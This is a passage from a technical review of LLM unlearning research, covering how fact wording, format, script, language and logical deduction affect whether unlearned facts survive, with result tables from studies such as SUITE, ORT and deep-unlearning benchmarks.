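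The separate recency effect, in which forgetting is slowest right after the model has learned the forget set, concerns how quickly the model forgets rather than how far the forgetting spreads. In the two orders in the table where U came last, unlearning made U unlikely but did not spread to C.

### How many wordings the model learned from

A model may have learned that Marant was born in Tartu from one sentence or from many. To compare these cases, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, writing each fact in either one wording or three. They used two sets of facts, one from TOFU and one with 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 people. They trained Llama-2-7B on both sets and Gemma-2-2B on the second. They then tried to remove some of the facts with gradient ascent or with task arithmetic, which subtracts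 the parameter changes produced by training on the forget set.

When a model learns a fact from a single wording, its recall depends heavily on that wording. After Llama-2-7B learned the family facts in one wording each, it gave the correct completion an average probability of 0.95 in the training sentences but only 0.47 in reworded ones. When it learned each fact in three wordings, the average for new wordings rose to 0.68.

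Wu and colleagues tested forgetting on wordings that appeared in neither training nor unlearning. As unlearning became stronger, they recorded the share of the original probability that remained for the facts to be forgotten and for those to be kept. They plotted one share against the other and used the area under the curve as the score. A score of 0.5 means both kinds of fact disappear at the same rate, and a higher score means the method removes the targeted facts faster than the others. The table averages their results over twelve combinations of model, dataset, unlearning method and number of wordings in the forget set.

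| Wordings per fact in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| One for every fact | 0.61 |
| Three for facts to be forgotten, one for the others | 0.58 |
| One for facts to be forgotten, three for the others | 0.66 |
| Three for every fact | 0.65 |

Teaching only the targeted facts in several wordings made unlearning less effective in all twelve combinations, though on TOFU the difference was just 0.01. Teaching only the other facts in several wordings helped in eleven combinations and made no difference in one, as did teaching every fact that way.

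In the first version of the paper, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) tested only models that had learned every fact in one wording and models that had learned every fact in several, and concluded that paraphrased training data improves unlearning. The published version finds the same difference between these models but adds the two mixed conditions, which show that the benefit does not come from paraphrasing the facts to be forgotten. The published results suggest that Marant's birthplace will be harder to remove if it appears on many web pages in different words while the facts about other composers appear once each.

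Wu and colleagues controlled the training data, so the data caused these differences. But the experiment does not separate the effect of varied wording from that of repetition. Within each pairing of model and dataset, all four conditions used the same number of passes through the training data, so a model that learned a fact in three wordings also saw it three times as often as a model that learned it in one. Training on the same sentence three times in each pass would show how much of the effect comes from varied wording.

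The score also combines removal of the targeted facts with preservation of the other facts, so it can be low because the targeted facts survive under new wordings or because the other facts disappear too. Wu and colleagues think paraphrases in the retain set help the model preserve the other facts, which would raise the score even if the targeted facts were no easier to remove.

### Facts learned in the same paragraph

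Because real texts usually state several facts together, Wu and colleagues also trained models on paragraphs that combined many facts about one person, then tried to remove single facts. The average score over the twelve combinations fell to 0.52, which means the methods removed the targeted facts hardly any faster than the others.

Unlearning worked better when each fact in the paragraph had its own sentence, with an average score of 0.61 on the family facts, compared with 0.50 when sentences mixed several facts. Removing all of a paragraph's facts about a person was also easier than removing just one of them, with an average score of 0.57 over the twelve combinations.

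Wu and colleagues suggest that a model links facts it learns from the same passage so closely that changing one affects the others. They cite earlier work in which a model's internal representation of a person's name came to encode all the facts in that person's biography. Their own experiments show that the layout of the training text matters, but they did not examine the models' internal representations and leave the mechanism to future work. A biography of Marant that gives her birthplace, teachers and first symphony in one sentence would pose a harder problem for a developer than a list of the same facts, even with the same removal request and unlearning method.

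## How much of a fact survives a change of wording, format or language?

If methods such as gradient ascent act mainly on wording, a fact should survive more often the more a question differs from the forget set. Researchers tested this in 2025 and 2026 with changes ranging from a different verb to a different language. They mostly found this pattern, but the amount that survives varies greatly between methods, and some models pass the tests only because they have become worse at answering questions in general.

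### Small rewordings of the same question

Skow and colleagues used SimNPO to make models forget English facts about TOFU's fictitious authors, then reworded the questions without changing their language. For each pair of paraphrase types, they took the questions available in both versions and recorded which version made the correct answer more likely. A type's win rate is the percentage of its comparisons that it won.

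| Type of rewording | Win rate before unlearning | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verb (such as "can" or "might") | 77.7 | 67.6 |
| Subordinate clauses | 54.5 | 58.8 |
| Sentence type (such as a request instead of a question) | 53.7 | 58.1 |
| Usual synonym | 52.1 | 47.4 |
| Synonym that fits the context | 53.0 | 45.7 |
| Information moved between clauses or sentences | 37.3 | 44.2 |
| One word for several, or several for one | 45.3 | 43.4 |
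| Active or passive voice | 38.8 | 43.0 |
| Word order | 37.6 | 41.7 |

After unlearning, questions with a modal verb left the most access to the facts in all three models. But they also had the highest win rate before unlearning, so their rank mostly reflects which questions the models answer easily. The change in win rate is more informative. It rose for all five types that rearrange or recast the sentence and fell for all four that mainly replace words. This fits the evidence that unlearning suppresses a sentence pattern, since a rearranged question departs further from the pattern. The changes are small, though, and Skow and colleagues could rank only nine of their 25 types. They had just 28 questions with a modal verb.

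A small change to the prompt can still affect how likely a model is to produce a single fact. After unlearning, one model gave an author's name a probability of 0.83 when the prompt began with "Tell me" and 0.62 when the prompt was a question that gave the date and place of birth in the opposite order.

### Blanks, options and single characters

A change of format can also change what the model has to write. The ORT benchmark, by Ye and colleagues, covers 200 famous people in four formats. The first two are plain questions and fill-in-the-blank items. The third tests the same knowledge as the blanks, but with multiple-choice items that the model answers with a letter. The fourth repeats the plain questions and tells the model to answer character by character, which forces it to use different tokens for the same name.

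They tried four methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used running text about each person for gradient ascent and NPO, and question-answer pairs for refusal tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer. The table gives the percentage by which each method reduced the average probability of the correct answer in Llama. Figures in brackets are the reductions on questions that the model should still answer.

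| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Character by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) | 15 (4) |
| NPO | 47 (6) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) | 17 (5) |
| Refusal tuning | 58 (48) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) | 19 (14) |
| DPO | 49 (33) | 27 (20) | 4 (1) | 12 (6) |

Ye and colleagues describe two patterns of failure, including cross-task transfer failure, in which forgetting weakens as the test format becomes less like the one used for unlearning. Refusal tuning on questions reduced the answer's probability by 58 per cent on plain questions, 34 per cent on fill-in-the-blank items and only 6 per cent on multiple choice.

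Unseen token generalisation failure occurs when the answer contains tokens that unlearning never suppressed. Gradient ascent worked about equally well on plain questions and fill-in-the-blank questions, because the answers to both contain the person's details in their usual spelling. It worked much less well when the answer was a letter such as B or a string of single characters.

The figures in brackets show that refusal tuning also reduced the probability of correct answers to plain questions by 48 per cent for facts it should have left alone, so most of the 58 per cent reflects a general tendency to refuse plain questions. On multiple choice, it had almost no effect specific to the people whose facts it should have removed.

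The multiple-choice percentages somewhat understate forgetting, because with four options even a model with no knowledge of the fact would give the right letter an average probability of 25 per cent. Gradient ascent lowered the probability from 71 to 57 per cent, which is 31 per cent of the way to 25, and refusal tuning lowered it 9 per cent of the way. Both shares are still well below those for the fill-in-the-blank questions.

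A list of options also shows the model the right answer, and recognising an answer may be easier than producing it, so the multiple-choice results can't establish that unfamiliar tokens are the cause. Answering character by character avoids this problem, and the Llama results in that format support the unfamiliar-token explanation. The Mistral results are harder to interpret. NPO reduced the probability of spelled-out answers by 80 per cent, compared with 53 per cent on plain questions, but it also reduced it by 72 per cent for facts that the model should have kept, so Mistral had largely lost the ability to answer in that format. On multiple choice, gradient ascent and NPO each achieved a reduction of less than 4 per cent with Mistral.

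### Reverse and indirect questions

Peleg and colleagues' questions come from a benchmark called SUITE, which covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact has a direct, a reverse and an indirect question.

One language model writes 15 versions of every test question, ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank items. A different model writes the versions used for training, so an unlearning method can't succeed by adapting to one model's style. Each fact has 45 test queries in total, and each query follows three questions that the model should still answer. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the 45 queries reveals it.

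Peleg and colleagues first trained on a reduced version of SUITE that copies the design of LKF, Singh and colleagues' dataset of little-known facts, and uses only direct questions to remove facts. They then trained on the full version, which adds reverse questions and a wider range of questions about what the model should keep. The table shows the percentage of the 25 Challenger facts that Llama-3.2-3B still revealed, so each fact counts for 4 percentage points.

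| Method | Removal questions in training | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | Direct | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| NPO | Direct | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 |
| RMU | Direct | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | Direct and reverse | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| NPO | Direct and reverse | 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
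| RMU | Direct and reverse | 8 | 68 | 96 | 100 |

A developer who tested only direct questions would conclude that NPO had removed 84 per cent of the facts and RMU 96 per cent. Under the full test, NPO had removed one fact and RMU none.

NPO failed mainly on reverse questions. Its loss had made the model unlikely to answer "73 seconds" when asked about Challenger, but not to answer "Challenger" when asked about 73 seconds. After training that included reverse questions, none of the model's answers to them revealed the fact. The full version also differs in its other questions, but the improvement was on exactly the type of question it added, so that addition is almost certainly the main cause.

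The better data hardly helped RMU. Peleg and colleagues found that their RMU model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", even in questions unrelated to the disaster, but not to the lower-case word. The method had apparently tied its scrambled activations to the name. Reverse and indirect questions do not contain the name, which would explain why they still elicited the fact.

A model can have a high rate on reverse questions without having kept the individual facts. Every reverse question about this topic has the same answer, Challenger, so a model can answer "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" without knowing the number. It could also guess. Five American shuttles flew in space, and a model that picked one at random for each of 15 versions would name Challenger at least once 96 per cent of the time. A real model's answers to paraphrases are far from independent,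 and gradient difference leaked only 8 per cent. But without a model that never learned about the disaster to compare against, nobody can tell how much of the 92 per cent for NPO comes from guessing.

Peleg and colleagues also removed all four topics one after another, using the full training data. In Llama-3.2-3B, 38 per cent of the facts still leaked under at least one query after gradient difference, and 29 per cent after NPO. In Ministral-3-3B, the figures were 6 per cent after gradient difference and 36 per cent after NPO. Adding queries in French and Spanish, role-play, and other prompts designed to get round a refusal raised these rates by at most 2 percentage points. That suggests the varied training questions helped with other languages too, although facts that had already leaked under one of the 45 queries could not add to the count.

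### The same words in another script

Writing a question in a different script keeps the same words but changes nearly all of its tokens. In the Hindi example from Skow and colleagues, unlearning with questions in Roman letters left the answer to the Devanagari version almost as likely as before, at 0.955.

They repeated the experiment with two model families, two random seeds, and both SimNPO and RMU, with the unlearning questions in one script or the other. The answers were always in Devanagari. For 318 facts, they compared how much the log-probability of the answer fell when the test question was in the script used for unlearning and when it was in the other script. With SimNPO, it fell by 6.05 more when the scripts matched, which reduces the answer's probability by a further factor of about 420. With RMU, it fell by 8.26 more, a further factor of about 3,900.

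Most other changes of wording can add or remove a hint. Here the question and answer have the same content in both versions, so the difference has to come from the form of the question. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a method can suppress a fact when the model is asked in one form and leave it accessible in another.

### From one language to 173 others

For a wider comparison, Skow and colleagues tested 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) separately in each of 27 languages, which gave 81 models. For each of these, they also trained a counterpart without the facts to be forgotten. They then applied three unlearning methods to each of the 81 models, always in the language used for fine-tuning.

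They stopped each run once it had removed at least 95 per cent of the model's access to the facts in that language. Without this rule, a method could look better in other languages just because it had trained longer. The table shows average removal, where 100 per cent means the answers are as likely as they are under the retrained model.

| Measure | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
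| Removal in the language of fine-tuning | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal with the question translated | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal with question and answer translated | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

Translating only the question restored little access to the unlearned facts on average. When the answer also had to be in another language, the methods' results diverged. RMU had matched the retrained model almost exactly in the language of fine-tuning, but it left about a third of the access in other languages and three-quarters in the worst one.

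These are shares of what a model had learned to say in each language, which was often not much, so a large share can still be a small probability. Fine-tuning raised the average probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the language of fine-tuning, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. In the last case, only 54 per cent of languages gained enough access for a meaningful test.

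The language in which unlearning works worst varies between models, so a tester can't find it by adding one or two difficult languages. Skow and colleagues looked for the worst language in 70 of the models. With SimNPO, no language was worst more than five times. RMU was more predictable, with Russian worst in 27 cases and English in ten. After gradient difference, 12 models did not exceed the retrained model's level in any language.

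Leakage is more obvious in models that learned the facts in several languages. In a test of nine models, each fine-tuned in six languages, a judge model assessed freely generated answers rather than probabilities. After unlearning in English alone, 55 per cent of the answers disclosed the fact in full. Unlearning in all six languages lowered this to 14 per cent but made more of the answers unreadable.

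### Learning in one language and unlearning in another

A developer may have only English examples for removing a fact that the model learned from Turkish pages. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) varied the language of learning and the language of removal separately. They translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in one of the five languages, and used DPO to remove 1 per cent of TOFU's authors in each of the five. They scored each answer with an entailment model that compares it with the correct one.

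The table shows the change in score, in points, when the questions were in the language in which the model had learned the facts. The figures are averages over five choices of authors.

| Language of learning (score before) | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
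| German (90) | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian (95) | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish (99) | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning worked when its examples were in the language in which the model had learned the facts, and mostly failed otherwise. The main exceptions were facts learned in German or Turkish and unlearned with English examples. The model had scored only 11 on the Turkish facts when tested in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Forgetting can evidently spread from a language in which the model scores poorly on the facts.

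The effect is weaker in the other direction, with Turkish examples lowering the English score by only 16 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that unlearning spreads further from languages that make up a large share of the original training data, such as English and Chinese. The table supports this for English but not for Chinese. German examples had a larger effect than Chinese ones on facts learned in English, Russian and Turkish, although Xiang and colleagues count German as less common in the data.

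They also conclude that transfer is stronger between languages that share a script or a family. English and German, which share both, fit this well. The evidence for script alone is weak. They compare Turkish, which uses Latin letters, with Chinese, which doesn't, and neither is related to English. The English score fell by 16 ± 13 points for Turkish and 7 ± 9 for Chinese, so the difference could be due to chance.

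When tested in a language other than the one in which they had learned the facts, the models scored between 4 and 16 even before unlearning, so there was little to forget. But many of these failures came from having to answer in the other language rather than from being asked in it. When Xiang and colleagues asked German questions about facts learned in English and told the model to reply in English, its score before unlearning rose from 11 to 72. Skow and colleagues saw the same contrast in their probabilities. A test that translates both question and answer can therefore miss facts that anyone could still retrieve by asking in German for an English reply.

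In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught models facts and removed them in four languages at once, then tested the models in four others. They invented 250 people with 20 attributes each and fine-tuned Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on 200 of these people. One set of training languages used the Latin script (English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans) and the other did not (Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai). The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after NPO removed two of the people.

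| Model and script of training languages | Training languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Latin | 100 → 83 | 77 → 68 |
| Gemma, other scripts | 100 → 80 | 79 → 69 |
| Qwen, Latin | 100 → 57 | 43 → 23 |
| Qwen, other scripts | 99 → 9 | 27 → 5 |

Relative to its starting level, accuracy fell nearly as much in the other languages as in the training languages. For Qwen trained in Latin-script languages, it fell by 43 per cent in those languages and 48 per cent in the others. These figures come from only 40 facts about two people, so the exact values mean little, but the differences between the models are large.

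Forgetting was much weaker when more people had to be removed. With ten people, NPO lowered Gemma's average probability per token from 1.00 to 0.89 in the Latin-script training languages, and the model still answered every question correctly. Hwang and colleagues' choice of settings probably contributed to this. They chose settings under which a model kept about 90 per cent of its probability on facts it should remember, whereas Skow's team trained until the target facts were nearly gone. Hwang's results therefore show how much a method removes within a limit on damage, while Skow's show how far a fixed amount of forgetting spreads.

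Within that limit, LingTea, a method designed for several languages, did better than the others. It changes how the model learns to keep other knowledge, and it came first in 72 of 84 comparisons in languages left out of training and in 58 of 84 in the training languages.

Sometimes a model still gave the fact after unlearning, but in a different language from the question. One model had answered an English question with "wolves" before unlearning, and afterwards its most likely word was "lobos", Spanish for "wolves". A check for the English word would count the fact as forgotten.

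All three multilingual studies found that forgetting spreads unevenly beyond the language of unlearning. They do not agree on what determines which languages it reaches. Hwang and colleagues found no general trend by script or by how common a language is in training data. Most of the worst cases in the 174-language test were rare languages, but Russian and Chinese also appeared repeatedly.

### Differences between methods and between kinds of fact

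RMU shows the widest gap between trained and untrained wordings, both in SUITE and across languages. Gradient difference shows the narrowest, but partly because it damages the model. After training on the reduced version of SUITE, the model answered 24 per cent of the questions it should still have been able to answer, down from 51 per cent.

The settings can matter as much as the choice of method. When Peleg and colleagues raised the learning rate of gradient difference from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ on the full version of SUITE, the share of Challenger facts that at least one query revealed fell from 40 per cent to zero. RMU's weakness is harder to attribute to tuning, because queries still revealed at least 76 per cent of the facts at every learning rate they tried. One of those rates was so high that the model's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test dropped to 24 per cent, about the level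 of guessing.

The multilingual studies mostly use invented facts that the researchers added by fine-tuning, so they can compare the unlearned model with one retrained without those facts. However, a fact learned from a few uniform question-answer pairs may be tied more closely to its wording, and may be easier to remove, than one learned from many documents. ORT uses real famous people and SUITE uses real events, but neither benchmark has a retrained model for comparison.

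*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* also tests this, using claims from papers in the original training data of OLMo, an open model. The researchers wrote up to eight questions per claim, in four formats such as true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank, and split them into two separate sets. They used one set for unlearning and tested the model on both.

In several cases, forgetting was limited to the set used for unlearning. When gradient difference was applied to the first of two sets of claims from computer science, OLMo's accuracy fell from 94 to 58 per cent on that set but only from 89 to 88 per cent on the second. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 94 to 74 per cent on the first set and rose from 78 to 80 per cent on the second. Real facts from pretraining can therefore survive unlearning, as invented ones can.

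Other runs don't fit this pattern. When the researchers used the second set for unlearning in OLMo instead, accuracy fell by only 6 points on that set but by 16 on the first, which unlearning had not used. On medical claims, NPO with a retain term lowered Llama's accuracy on both sets, from 72 to 27 per cent on one and from 56 to 15 on the other. Llama's accuracy on a broad test of academic subjects also fell, from 65 to 47 per cent, so at least part of this may be general damage. The changes on the two sets are also hard to compare directly, because the sets contain different types of question and guessing alone gives about 50 per cent on true-or-false items.

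All of these experiments used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Larger models might link different wordings of a fact more closely, so that forgetting one affects the others more. They might also carry each fact into more languages and formats, where it could survive unlearning. The three models in the 174-language test were similar in size but differed in how much facts carried over to other languages. When both question and answer were in a new language, fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.14 in Tiny Aya, a model built for many languages, and by only 0.03 in Llama.

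The translations are another source of error, because all three multilingual studies used language models to produce them. Hwang and colleagues checked theirs by translating them back into English, without native speakers of each language. A badly worded question in a rare language can make a model fail even if it still has the fact, so low probabilities in those languages are weaker evidence of forgetting than the same probabilities in English.

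## Must a model also forget the facts that imply the target?

Suppose a model no longer reveals who Ilse Marant's father is, under any wording or in any language. It still gives Jaan as her brother and Peeter as Jaan's father. A user who asks about both facts can work out that Peeter is probably Ilse's father too. The user never asks for the forgotten fact, so the definition of semantic forgetting doesn't count the answers as a leak. Researchers disagree about whether it should.

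### Facts, rules and what follows from them

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, argue that a model has not properly forgotten a fact while others it knows still imply it. They write each fact as a triple, such as (Ilse, father, Peeter), and add rules that derive new facts from old ones. A rule for the example is

(A, brother, B) and (B, father, C) → (A, father, C)

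The deductive closure of a set of facts K under the rules R, written Ω(K, R), contains K and everything that follows from it by applying the rules as often as possible. If an unlearning method removes the facts U from K, it has deeply unlearned the target k when

k is not in Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U means the facts that remain. Removing only (Ilse, father, Peeter) fails this test, because the rule brings the fact back. Wu and colleagues call that superficial unlearning. It differs from superficial forgetting, in which the fact itself survives under another phrasing.

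The developer also has to remove either the fact that Jaan is Ilse's brother or that Peeter is Jaan's father. Either fact, together with the target, forms a minimal deep unlearning set, meaning that removing only part of the set would not block the deduction.

Their measure of removal, recall, is the share of a minimal set that the method has removed, taking whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still has. Suppose a model has ten facts and a method removes Ilse's father, her brother and her birthplace. Recall is 1 because these include a whole minimal set of two facts, and accuracy is 7/8 because the method also removed one of the other eight. Removing only her father would give a recall of 0.5 and an accuracy of 1.

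If recall is below 1, even at 0.8, anyone who knows the rules can still deduce the target from the facts that remain. If they couldn't, the removed facts would include a whole minimal set, and recall would be 1. Wu and colleagues can't check every minimal set, so they generate a random sample, and their estimate of recall can be too low.

### Removing one family relationship

To test existing methods, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people spanning four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four models on the facts and tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time. The table shows average accuracy once recall reached at least 0.8. The last method, Who's Harry Potter, trains a copy of the model heavily on the target and then lowers the probability of tokens the copy is more likely to produce.

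| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task arithmetic | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even in the best result, removing one relationship also removed 23 per cent of the other facts. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, but preventing the model from deducing it sometimes required removing more than ten facts. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. In the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved over 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships.

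The methods' forget set contained only the target, so they could remove the premises, the facts from which the target follows, only as a side effect. The experiment therefore shows that this side effect is a poor way to block deductions, but not that a developer who included the premises in the forget set would do as badly. It also checks each fact with a single question, so a premise can count as removed even if a differently worded question would still elicit it. The rules also allow no exceptions, although half-brothers can have different fathers.

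### A judge instead of fixed rules

Many real inferences are only probable. A user who learns from a model that someone attends a company's board meetings and signs its executive decisions might guess that this person is the chief executive. *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rules with a judge model to capture such clues.

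They selected 200 facts that each tested model knew from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia. For each target, they asked the unlearned model about related facts and kept those it affirmed with sufficient confidence. These facts form a subgraph, a network of chains up to three facts long that could connect the target's subject to its object. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated how well the target followed from the subgraph alone, from 0 for impossible to infer to 5 for very certain. The effectiveness score is the average of

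(rating before unlearning − rating after) / rating before

so it is 1 if the judge can no longer infer anything. For comparison, the judge also rated each target from the model's confidence in that fact alone.

Wei and colleagues tested five methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 40 settings. Including the related facts lowered the score by at least 20 per cent in 33 of them and by more than 30 per cent in 27. Some of these percentages make the effect look larger than it was. When they trained Llama on random answers, the score fell by 74 per cent, but only from 0.027 to 0.007, because the method had hardly removed the target in the first place.

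The results are more informative where unlearning worked without ruining the model. Only two settings scored above 0.5 for the target alone while leaving at least 80 per cent of the answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Including the related facts lowered one score from 0.690 to 0.585 and the other from 0.702 to 0.534. Related facts therefore matter even when unlearning seems to work, though less than the largest percentages suggest.

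To check the judge, Wei and colleagues took 50 targets, hid parts of their subgraphs, and compared the judge's ratings with those of three PhD students. The ratings correlated strongly. When the judge gave a higher rating, the students had often missed a connection because the subgraph was so large, with 50 to 100 facts. When the students gave a higher rating, the judge had usually overlooked an inference with several steps. A manual review of the judge's reasoning on the 50 subgraphs found no use of outside knowledge.

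One of their examples shows how loose the inferences can be. A model had become uncertain whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The judge could still infer it from two facts the model retained, that the firm was linked to Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned the building. The guess is reasonable, but a firm linked to a building's owner may not have designed the building. The same two facts would support the guess even in a model that had never learned who designed Brookfield Place.

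### Questions that depend on the target

A model can also reason from the target to its consequences. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask questions that require the forgotten fact as an intermediate step, whereas SUITE's indirect questions describe an event without naming it. For example, if a model must forget that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, they ask on which continent he held citizenship. They use six kinds of inference, including chains like this one, elimination of alternatives, and reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

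How much a model seems to have forgotten depends heavily on the kind of inference the test requires. Task arithmetic lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 59 per cent on direct questions and 64 per cent on chains, but by only 28 per cent on backward reasoning. Zhai and colleagues' method lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 80 per cent on direct questions and not at all on backward reasoning.

RMU produced the opposite pattern, lowering Llama's accuracy by only 22 per cent on direct questions but by 88 per cent on questions that combine two conditions. The model still knew most of the facts, so it had probably become worse at combining them. If a model fails a question with several steps, that is therefore weak evidence of forgetting unless the model can still answer similar questions about other facts.

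Dahal and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction as the first two cases. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, NPO scored 0.64 on direct questions and 0.41 on multi-step questions. Their own method scored 1 on both, even though it trains the model to preserve facts near the target. But questions about consequences can't show whether the preserved facts would let someone deduce the target.

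### Removing the premises on purpose

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, added premises to the forget set, which the family experiment had not done. Their targets were 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels. One was that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents. They searched each model for chains of facts that support a target and compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets with all the supporting facts they found, and the targets with a selection of them.

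The method selects a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain found. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it. If a model assigns 90 per cent confidence to Jaan being Ilse's brother and 60 per cent to Peeter being Jaan's father, the method removes the second fact.

The table shows the results for NPO. The score for broken chains is 1 if the model gets at least one fact wrong in every supporting chain, and otherwise depends on how far its confidence in the weakest fact of each chain has fallen. The other columns give the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

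| Forget set | Qwen3.5-27B, chains broken | Qwen, neighbours unchanged | Gemma4-31B, chains broken | Gemma, neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Removing all the supporting facts severely damaged Gemma, whose score on a reasoning test also fell to zero. Removing only the minimum cut avoided this, but left many of Gemma's chains at least partly intact. In Qwen, removing the minimum cut broke nearly as many chains as removing all the supporting facts, and did less damage to neighbouring facts. But unlearning the targets alone had already broken most of Qwen's chains, so much of the effect came from damage to facts outside the forget set.

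The problem grows with the number of targets. For Qwen, the score averaged over five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search found fewer of the supporting chains for the additional targets. A minimum cut breaks only the chains that a search has found, so someone might still deduce the target by another route.

### Fan fiction and other derived text

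A model trained on a novel can learn its characters, style and typical plots as well as individual facts. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether common measures of unlearning detect such knowledge when it survives. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on twelve fantasy novels and related fan fiction, then used NPO to remove one novel. They scored sentences from its fan fiction with Min-K%, which uses the probabilities of a text's least likely tokens to estimate whether the model was trained on it. Sentences appeared less forgotten as their similarity to the novel in the model's activations decreased.

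A simpler explanation for this result is that the fan fiction was in the fine-tuning data but not in the forget set, so a test for training data should recognise it even if the model no longer knows the novel. A model retrained on everything except the novel would probably give similar results.

The main experiment avoids this problem by using new sentences. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on the forget set and generated sentences to which the copy assigned a higher probability than the original did. They rewrote these sentences to make their activations differ more from those of the forget set. They then compared the sentences' scores on seven tests with the forget set's scores, using three models, two unlearning methods and three forget sets.

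The average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1 per cent). The derived sentences appeared less forgotten in 68 of these and more forgotten in nine. Of the 68, 38 came from the novel, 15 from toxic comments and 15 from texts on biological weapons.

Passing a test on the forget set therefore doesn't guarantee passing it on related text. But Jia and colleagues chose sentences likely to reveal a difference, so 61.1 per cent is not an estimate of how often derived knowledge survives. When the sentences didn't have to be as far from the forget set, the differences shrank, some of them nearly to zero. A sentence can also become more likely because it shares the novel's vocabulary, even if it states nothing that happens in the novel. Comparing the scores with those of a retrained model would help to distinguish this effect from surviving knowledge,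 but Jia and colleagues considered retraining too expensive.

### Is a fact forgotten if someone can deduce it?

Wu, Wei and Wang and their colleagues do not consider a fact forgotten if someone can still reconstruct it from the model's other answers. Making a user ask two questions instead of one does not better protect the person who wanted the fact removed.

The opposing argument takes the retrained model as the ideal. If its training data included both premises but never stated who Ilse's father was, the retrained model might deduce the answer too. Suppose it names Peeter with probability 0.40. An unlearned model that names him with probability 0.02 is then at a distance of at least 0.38 from the ideal, although it reveals less. By this standard, removing the premises is a mistake, because the retrained model was trained on them. Jeung and colleagues apply the same standard when they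 expect a method to preserve facts that other documents also state.

*UnUnlearning* (2024) adds that premises often have other uses. In its example, a model recognises a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, and a tiger as a big, striped cat. The model also needs the concepts "big" and "striped" to recognise a zebra. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, its components remain, and removing them too would damage the concept of a zebra.

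Both sides can be right, because privacy requests differ. If Ilse only withdraws permission to use a page that names her father, the model may still deduce who he is from the remaining pages. If she wants the model not to help anyone identify him, the ideal model must lack at least one premise from every deduction that would do so. Jia and colleagues associate privacy with removing exact data points, while Wu and colleagues cite data protection law as a reason for removing facts.

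Copyright requests also differ. If a publisher only wants to stop the model from reciting a biography of Marant, the model can keep both premises. A novelist may also object to new stories about the same characters, and a test on fan fiction makes sense for that request. However, a model retrained without the novel could still learn the characters from fan fiction, so an unlearned model that matches the retrained one might not satisfy the novelist.

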